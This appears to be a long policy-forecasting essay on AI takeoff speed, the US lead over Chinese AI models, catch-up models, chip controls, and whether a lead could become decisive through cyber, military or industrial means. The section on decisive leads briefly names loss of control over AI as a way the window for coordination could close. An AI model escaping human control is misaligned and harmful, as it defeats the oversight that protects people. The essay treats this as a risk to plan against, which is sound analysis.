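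All the forecasters behind that update now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their forecasts imply a short gap between the two milestones. For example, suppose a forecaster gave the superhuman researcher a 70 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50 percent chance. TED-AI would then also arrive by that date in five out of seven cases where the superhuman researcher did.

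The forecasters reached these figures partly by extending recent trends. If research taste keeps improving in a straight line, a superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from the same company over the same short period.

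The forecasters also ran the AI Futures Model many times and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. This result needs more caution than any other in the update, because the filter discards nearly all the outcomes that were likely under the model, and the remaining runs depend on unusual combinations of settings that the forecasters had little reason to examine closely. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates became later, because that implies AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

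Others who took the same evidence seriously reached somewhat different conclusions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, and also against plans that need more time than that.

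### Can a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

An AI company can copy its AI researchers until it runs out of chips to run them on, but it also needs those chips for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a million brilliant AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them.

How much this matters depends on the formula that combines labour with computing power. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the two together, so more labour always helps a little. The AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements, which means that an abundance of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that chips stay fixed and labour begins with a weight of one quarter, which is within Kwa's range. With the AI Futures Model's median degree of complementarity (a parameter of −0.15, where zero would be Cobb-Douglas), research output grows as follows:

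| Labour multiplied by | Output with Cobb-Douglas | Output with slight complements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 32 times | 5.2 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 6.8 times |

A small change in an exponent introduces a ceiling. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10 to 100 times over the period he models, a range in which the two formulas still roughly agree. That is a fair defence of a forecast for 2032, but a weaker defence of forecasts for the period after research is fully automated, when the amount of AI labour could grow much further.

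Better research taste offers a way past the ceiling because it makes each experiment more valuable, rather than adding researchers who must wait to run experiments. The fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model depend on such improvements in taste. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power efficiently on TasteVal, which is some evidence that AI can get more out of each experiment, at least when someone else has chosen the research question.

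Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what the Anthropic findings show about each. He now thinks the first link, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had thought. Benchmark scores had risen by about two years' worth of progress, and he would not have expected that to add so much labour. The third link, from more total research effort to better AI, looks a bit stronger, because METR thought progress had become easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help.

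Computing power matters at the middle link, where more labour becomes more total research effort. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while the growth of its training compute did not accelerate. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power accelerates too. But he finds it plausible that chips cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would never discover them. He thinks METR's failure to find a bottleneck is only weak evidence against this. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but remains uncertain.

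In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions whether AI labour caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic very probably did increase its experimental compute, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. He cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

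That would be a sizeable contribution, but it cannot explain a doubling in the pace of progress by itself. Other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.6 (2 divided by 1.24). At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the remaining factor would be just 1.05. The strength of Tadepalli's argument therefore depends on how much faster Anthropic's progress is and how many chips it added.

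His second argument is that AI speeds up research less than Anthropic's staff think. In informal polls, they reported that AI had made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a factor of seven to explain the acceleration, but he dropped it after working out that it implied Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, comparing current AI with the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their headcount or 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the current AI. He calculates that such answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times in researchers' work and only 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress, though he thinks the true speed-up is somewhat higher.

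The two companies may really differ, and people are bad at imagining trades they will never have to make. Still, respondents to the OpenAI question had to say what they would trade for AI's help, so it is a better measure than a poll asking how many times faster they feel. If labour has contributed less than METR supposes and chips have contributed more, the feedback loop is weaker, and future acceleration will depend more on how fast companies can build data centres.

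### From a superhuman researcher to superhuman everything

An AI that excels at AI research may not quickly become as good at law, medicine or military strategy. The AI Futures Model treats this step as little more than another milestone in AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually dispute this step. They argue that AI would still need data from other fields, which it cannot produce by running experiments on itself. METR studied the automation of AI research at Anthropic, so its findings don't count against this argument.

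A similar problem may arise within AI research. A researcher can check within weeks whether a method that worked in a small experiment also works at full scale, but it takes much longer to find out whether the measure being improved reflects anything of real value. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, treats these as two kinds of research taste and adapts the AI Futures Model so that they can improve at different rates. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the modified model reaches TED-AI in June 2027. If the second, harder kind improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

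This one assumption therefore adds 20 months, about as much as the difference between b values of 0.7 and 1.2 in the five-doublings example. The figure of half a standard deviation is a guess, but there is reason to expect slower progress on judgements that are hard to check, because AI learns fastest where it gets quick and reliable feedback. The length of the delay would also depend on how widely companies had deployed AI by then, since each use in a hospital or law firm could supply some of the missing data.

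### Why progress bunches at the end

A takeoff of 18 months sounds like a year and a half of steady warning. In most models it is nothing of the kind, because AI's contribution to research is greatest near the end. The worked example in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how uneven the path can be. It measures capability on an index F, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Capability grows at the rate:

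F′ = θ × 10^F × √(xK)

Here K is the company's computing power, x is the share it spends on improving AI's capabilities, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The term 10^F makes research at TED-AI ten times as productive as research at the Automated Coder. Computing power doubles every six months, and because of the square root, this alone doubles the pace of research every year. By month 18, the two effects together make progress about 28 times as fast as at the start.

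The first quarter of the index takes 11 months, the second takes 4 months, the third takes 2 months and the last takes 1 month. AI is therefore only halfway along the index after 15 months of an 18-month takeoff. The 18-month length and the tenfold rise in productivity are both assumptions, and a smaller rise would spread progress more evenly.

Gan finds that if the company halves the share of computing power it spends on research, takeoff on such a path lasts 22.1 months, only about four months longer. Research output falls by less than half because of the square root, and the company reaches each later stage with more chips than it otherwise would have.

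Bunching matters for coordination because governments tend to respond to what they can see. If officials in this example waited until the index reached the halfway mark, they would have about three months left, less time than most negotiations need to agree on an agenda. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard of catastrophe falls within those months, since more capable AI is harder to control.

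Whether a real takeoff would end in such a rush depends on the same ratio b. In the example of five doublings, the last takes one month at b = 0.7 but more than eight months at b = 1.2. Growing computing power would shorten the last doubling at b = 1.2 to about three and a half months, roughly as long as the first. Progress would then be nearly steady, and officials would have about as much time to react at the end as at the beginning.

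## How far ahead is the leader, and how fast could a rival catch up?

On most recent measurements, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. If American companies stopped work tomorrow, their Chinese rivals would probably need longer than that to catch up, because they would have less and less American work to copy. One common estimate is about a year. Unlike the current lead, which tests can measure, the catch-up time has to be inferred, and it depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

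### The lead in months

Evaluators express a lead in months by combining many test results into one score. They then measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Using one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

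CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. CAISI downloads Chinese models, tests them on its own servers, and scores them with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together.

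Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Chinese companies make the best open models, but they now keep some of their strongest ones closed, so this gap is only a rough guide to China's position. At the index's long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a four-month lag. But the best score rises in jumps, so a follower can fall many points behind a model that is only a few months old.

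*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to deal with these jumps. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in month 12, and American models scored 148 in month 4 and 153 in month 8. Matching it to the weaker American model gives a lag of eight months, which is too long, and matching it to the stronger one gives four, which is too short. Drawing a line between the two American scores gives 6.4 months. The essay's preferred method is to fit smooth trends to both countries' scores.

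American companies are closer to one another, and the lead changes hands. By one calculation, using data up to early 2026, OpenAI was never more than 5.7 months behind the frontier, Anthropic never more than 7.1 and Google DeepMind never more than 7.2. Each had also led or come within about a month of the frontier. If an American leader slowed down alone, another American company would therefore probably be the first to overtake it. The same calculation puts DeepSeek only 1.8 months behind in January 2025, less than half the smallest gap that Epoch AI reports for any Chinese model. Estimates depend so much on method that a difference of two or three months between published ones means little.

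### Why tests give different pictures

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see. But *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

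CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The table compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
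| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models score near the maximum on the first two tests, so those scores can't show whether one is ahead. This is a reason for caution about China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A 3 percent gap could be a few weeks of progress on a hard test or a year on an easy one.

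Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, which CAISI has not published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Comparing release dates also leaves out the time companies hold models back. The leader's actual lead equals its public lead plus the time it holds models back, minus the time the follower does. If American companies use a model internally for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, a public lead of six months is an actual lead of nine. The hidden part of the lead matters most once AI does AI research, because a company can use a model for research before releasing it.

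### The gap in computing power

The American lead is much larger when measured in chips. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. That comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, as well as the American chips that Chinese companies use. Some of these are smuggled, and others sit legally in foreign data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Spending also suggests a large lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

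Companies with a tenth of the chips can be only months behind, partly because they use their chips more efficiently and partly because following takes fewer resources than leading, since a follower already knows which approaches work. Test scores also reflect past investment, whereas a chip shortage affects models that haven't been built yet. If the chip gap keeps growing, the lead in months could grow too, though a follower could offset some of that by copying more.

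### How much do Chinese companies copy?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but that analysts don't think this is the only explanation for the narrowing gap. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. According to the review, China is doing this partly to offset tightening American limits on its access to chips. Anthropic gives distillation more weight than the analysts do, and says that distillation and getting round the chip controls are the two workarounds that have kept Chinese companies close.

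Nobody has a good way to separate these contributions. *America First*, an essay on Kimi K3, argues that the model definitely borrowed from American models, but its only estimate of how much is an independent researcher's rough guess. It adds that American companies have adopted techniques that Chinese companies pioneered.

Test results don't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse to help with attacks, leaving a follower little to copy. But GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in cyber tasks than overall, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

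Better evidence may come from what happens when copying gets harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad and could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. These reports come from unnamed insiders, and models are often late for ordinary reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November. But if Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that will suggest that copying and foreign chips mattered a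 great deal.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for anyone considering a slowdown, how the gap would change if American companies slowed matters more than its current size. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If American progress stopped, smuggled chips would keep working, but there would be no new American models to distil.

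### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

Gan turns this question into a formula. Suppose the leader halts with a capability gap of G₀ between it and the follower. The follower closes the gap in two ways: its own research closes a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap G remains. The gap therefore changes at the rate:

G′ = −(a + δG)

Solving this for the gap after t months gives:

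G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The gap reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, which is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. (It is unrelated to the usable window U.) The catch-up time is then:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so its raw lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves only u:

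T / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With almost no diffusion, this ratio is close to 1, and the follower catches up in about as many months as it was behind. The ratio rises the more the follower depends on diffusion.

The numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan takes both figures as given and works backwards to the value of u that makes them consistent:

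| Raw lead | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

If the six-month lead is counted as 100 points, the follower advances at nearly 17 points a month in the first month after the halt, with about 13 coming from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After six months it has closed 69 points. Closing the remaining 31 takes another six months, and by the end it is advancing by only 3.4 points a month.

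The 80 percent diffusion share comes from the model, and nobody has measured it. It is also sensitive to the inputs, and would fall to 58 percent if the follower needed nine months instead of 12 to close a six-month lead. The AI Futures Project expected a slow catch-up partly because it already believed that much of China's progress came from American models and algorithms. Citing the 80 percent as evidence of copying would therefore be circular.

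### If the follower can do its own research

Gan also has a fuller version of the model, in which research accelerates as it did in the 18-month takeoff example. It gives almost the same diffusion share, 81 percent, for the same lead and catch-up time. Research speed again rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips does research half as fast. The table keeps the lead at six months and makes the follower steadily more self-reliant:

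| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Computing power that this speed implies | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

The 12-month estimate thus corresponds to a follower with less than 2 percent of the leader's computing power, which looks too low for China. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. China would then have about 9 percent of the American total, and at that ratio Gan's model gives a catch-up time of about nine months. Under looser controls, China would have more chips and catch up sooner. The comparison is rough, since both countries divide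 their chips among several companies and Chinese researchers may use each chip more or less efficiently than American ones. But it suggests that a year is an optimistic estimate of how long the United States could stop and remain ahead.

### What chip controls and security could add

Chip controls slow the follower's own research, while better security and safeguards against distillation reduce diffusion. Starting from a catch-up time of 12 months, Gan finds that slowing the follower's research by 25 percent lengthens it to 13.5 months. Because research speed scales with the square root of computing power, this would require removing 44 percent of the follower's computing power. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives 13.3 months, and halving diffusion gives 14.9. If diffusion stopped on the day of the halt, the model's equations would give about 20 months.

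Whether slowing the follower's research or reducing diffusion works better depends on the size of the raw lead. In the simpler version of the model, a small percentage cut in the follower's research adds about that percentage of the raw lead to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds about that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is still 12 months but the lead is only four, reducing diffusion is twice as effective as slowing research. If the lead is eight months, slowing research is twice as effective. Because the size of the lead is uncertain, it is also unclear which policy to favour.

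These calculations ignore what each measure would cost and whether it would work. They also treat the two as separate, although Anthropic points out that distillation requires chips, so a chip shortage would hinder both. Most seriously, they omit theft. They assume gradual diffusion, but a spy who stole the leader's best model could close the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so it argues that slowing AI development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would.

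### How far the leader can slow down

A leader need not stop altogether. If it advances at a steady pace v, the gap moves towards the level where the leader's progress equals the follower's:

G = (v − a) / δ

This is positive whenever v is greater than a, so the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the six-month example, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its original pace and stay ahead indefinitely. If it slowed further, the follower would eventually pass it, unless the leader completed its takeoff first.

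In the fuller version of the model, a leader that normally spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable could cut that share to 0.86 percent without losing its lead. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5 percent and spends a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead and still lose much of its safety margin. If the leader in the six-month example halved its pace, the gap would settle at 37 points instead of 100. If the leader then halted completely, the follower would close the gap in less than seven months instead of 12. The leader would therefore have over five months less for a full pause, or for responding if a later agreement broke down.

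## When does a lead become decisive, and what could close the window sooner?

A lead becomes decisive when rivals can no longer catch up, hold out or retaliate. During a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous gap in AI capability. Turning that gap into power over other countries would probably take years, because the leader would have to build weapons and factories and find a way around nuclear deterrence. The main exception is a cyberattack that leaves a rival unable to use its nuclear weapons. Events such as loss of control over AI or a seizure of power by a small group could close the window for coordination earlier, without any country winning.

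### How a few months could decide the outcome

To argue that a lead could be decisive, Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. If takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader passes through the whole critical range before its nearest rival enters it. A project with a six-month lead would therefore finish a six-week takeoff before any rival began, but in an 18-month takeoff at least one rival would also be in the critical range for the last year.

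This comparison understates the leader's advantage when most progress comes near the end. In Gan's example, capability rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI over 18 months. Suppose a follower takes the same path six months later. The leader is at 0.10 when the follower reaches the Automated Coder, and the follower is at 0.29 when the leader reaches TED-AI. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has grown from 0.10 to 0.71. Even a one-month lead would produce a gap of 0.25 by the time the leader reaches TED-AI.

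Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in a 2024 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote. He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. But he expected armed forces without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A leader might therefore get out of reach in AI within months but need years to gain the military strength to exploit its lead.

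The Global Priorities Project argues that a slower takeoff gives competitors time to catch up with the leader, which makes a world with several powerful AI projects more likely.

The size of the lead needed for a decisive advantage is also disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the assumption that a particular level of capability beats everything below it. If AI develops through many small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that advancing the frontier may get harder with each step while following stays easy, which would prevent such large gaps. But they concede that AI might keep finding more efficient algorithms, which could let the leader pull far ahead unless those gains also diminish.

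### Can a gradual takeoff produce a winner?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead in AI can become decisive even if AI transforms the world gradually. He imagined a transformation like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

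He later realized that his argument wrongly assumed a lead measured in years would survive the acceleration. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and a 30-year lead is decisive, so the leader needs 3,000 ideas that nobody else has. If discovery becomes ten times as fast, the decisive lead falls to three years, but three years of progress now contain 3,000 ideas. A company that was three years ahead before the acceleration has only 300, so it still has to find the other 2,700 and keep them secret.

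Whether a leader can keep its lead depends on where its ideas come from. A leader that makes most of its own discoveries and hides them can keep its lead in years while its lead in ideas grows. If 90 percent of a leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in years shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

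Secrets may also leak more slowly relative to the pace of research. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that people leak, spy and copy at ordinary human speed even when AI does research much faster. On this view, a head start of years would certainly let a small nation outgrow everyone else, and months might be enough, provided that other countries neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. The argument is more convincing for knowledge that spreads through people than for the theft of a finished model.

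### From better models to military power

Believers in the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to provide new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences, coordinated drone swarms and cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate. According to Amadori and colleagues, these believers think the leader could then use force or threats to shut down every other AI programme, which would make its position permanent.

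These capabilities would take very different amounts of time to acquire. A leader could copy a cyberweapon as soon as its AI had written it, but would have to manufacture millions of drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that military strength depends largely on having enough weapons, and that robotics has progressed slowly. They also cite historical research on general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI progress is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

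Until the leader's security is much better, a follower might also keep up by stealing its models, though the follower would need the skill and chips to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. A company at level five could stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, but reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. AI could eventually help companies secure their systems, but nobody yet knows whether it will help defenders more than attackers.

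A rival that cannot steal the model could sabotage or bomb the data centre, and the temptation grows as a decisive lead seems nearer. An attack would stop one country from winning, but it could also start a war and end any chance of an agreement. The window for coordination would then close before any country had a decisive lead, since the attacker's aim is to prevent one.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the threat of sabotage a standing policy, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would refrain from building superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but not permanently. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a country advance without large data centres that rivals could target. If cyberdefences improved faster, missiles might become the only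 credible threat, and a mistaken report about a hidden project could then lead to a nuclear crisis.

### Could nuclear weapons hold off the leader?

A country with a large lead in AI might still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over anything Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation (Rodriguez, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*).

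To remove this limit, the leader would have to prevent retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to stop the surviving warheads.

Destroying every weapon is hard mainly because of submarines. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be catastrophic. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 60 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each.

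AI looks more useful against missile launchers on trucks, because the United States already collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can process. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, building decoys and driving the launchers faster. The attacker also couldn't test a disarming strike in advance, so a president would have to decide whether to believe advisers who said it was certain to work.

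In Rodriguez's interview, Winter-Levy says the main question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when a rival's nuclear forces are vulnerable. Sensors across the ocean floor and huge missile defences would take time to build, and other countries would see them. But better processing of existing intelligence might leave no visible sign, so the rival wouldn't know it needed to respond.

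Those who think deterrence will fail emphasise speed. *Superintelligence vs the second strike*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that technology has always moved slowly enough for countries to protect their ability to retaliate, but that automated military research could put the leader years, decades or even centuries ahead before its rivals adapt. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly argues that AI could make it practical to design and deploy the forces for a disarming strike. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* also accepts that superintelligence might yield a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm cyberdefences and disable an enemy's command systems.

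These replies are strongest when the weapon is software. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but someone has to build the factories first. Deterrence would probably survive at least until then against a purely physical threat. An attack on command networks could come much sooner, although the attacker still couldn't test it on the real target. A country might therefore have a decisive advantage without being confident enough to use it. Its rival might also strike first because it believed in an advantage that didn't exist.

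### How fast could automated industry grow?

If the leader can't win with software alone, the time it needs depends on how quickly AI can expand its industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year.

The estimate comes from US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did the work, the economy could build its own workforce and put nearly all its output into further growth. Binder calculates the fastest possible growth using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. Allowing for construction delays lengthens the doubling time to somewhat under two years. If only half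 of output were reinvested, the economy would double every 20 months.

Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so actual growth could be faster. It also assumes that AI can do essentially all physical work, though a few exceptions would still leave room for substantial growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task and support a twentyfold expansion.

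The build-out would start much more slowly, because the country would first need robots and the machines to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Vasco Grilo, in a note introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

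A head start of h months, with output doubling every D months, gives the leader 2^(h/D) times as much production as a follower on the same path:

| Head start | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every 20 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.09 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 4 times | 256 times |

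At the pace Binder expects early on, a six-month head start would give the leader about 9 percent more electricity. Even if production doubled every year, the leader would produce only 41 percent more than the follower. That would help in a war but be far from overwhelming. A lead of a few months becomes decisive through industry only if growth gets much faster or the follower fails to start growing.

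The follower might also begin with more factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast discussion with Davidson and MacAskill, considers whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. In that case, the first country to automate AI research might not be the one to gain a decisive advantage.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

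A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster than the others. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and describes its conclusions as tentative.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. But if AI lets a country turn output into more workers, who produce more output, its growth rate may rise as its economy expands. A simple equation for this is:

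Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's initial output and k sets the pace, so the initial growth rate is kY₀. Suppose two blocs produce 60 and 40 percent of world output, and the larger one initially grows at 10 percent a year. With no trade or copying between them, its share rises from 60 to 67 percent after five years and 86 percent after nine. A moderate lead can therefore become an enormous one, though the equation makes the larger bloc's output infinite in year ten, so it can't describe a real economy for that long.

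Forethought thinks that, because other countries can trade with each other, a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output at the start to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. The United States might also get there alone, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable rise in American output relative to that of other countries would take the American share to about 70 percent.

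No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. Forethought imagines a case where output temporarily falls to a third of its former level on both sides, leaving their shares of total output unchanged. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader would recover quickly and might accept the loss, but if they were doubling every year or two, the loss would set it back several years.

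Copying is a more serious obstacle, partly because American AI companies would have strong incentives to sell their services to factories abroad, where most of the world's workers and machines are. American AI might direct German workers to build robots in Germany, which would then build more robots there. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. It is unclear whether any government would make that effort.

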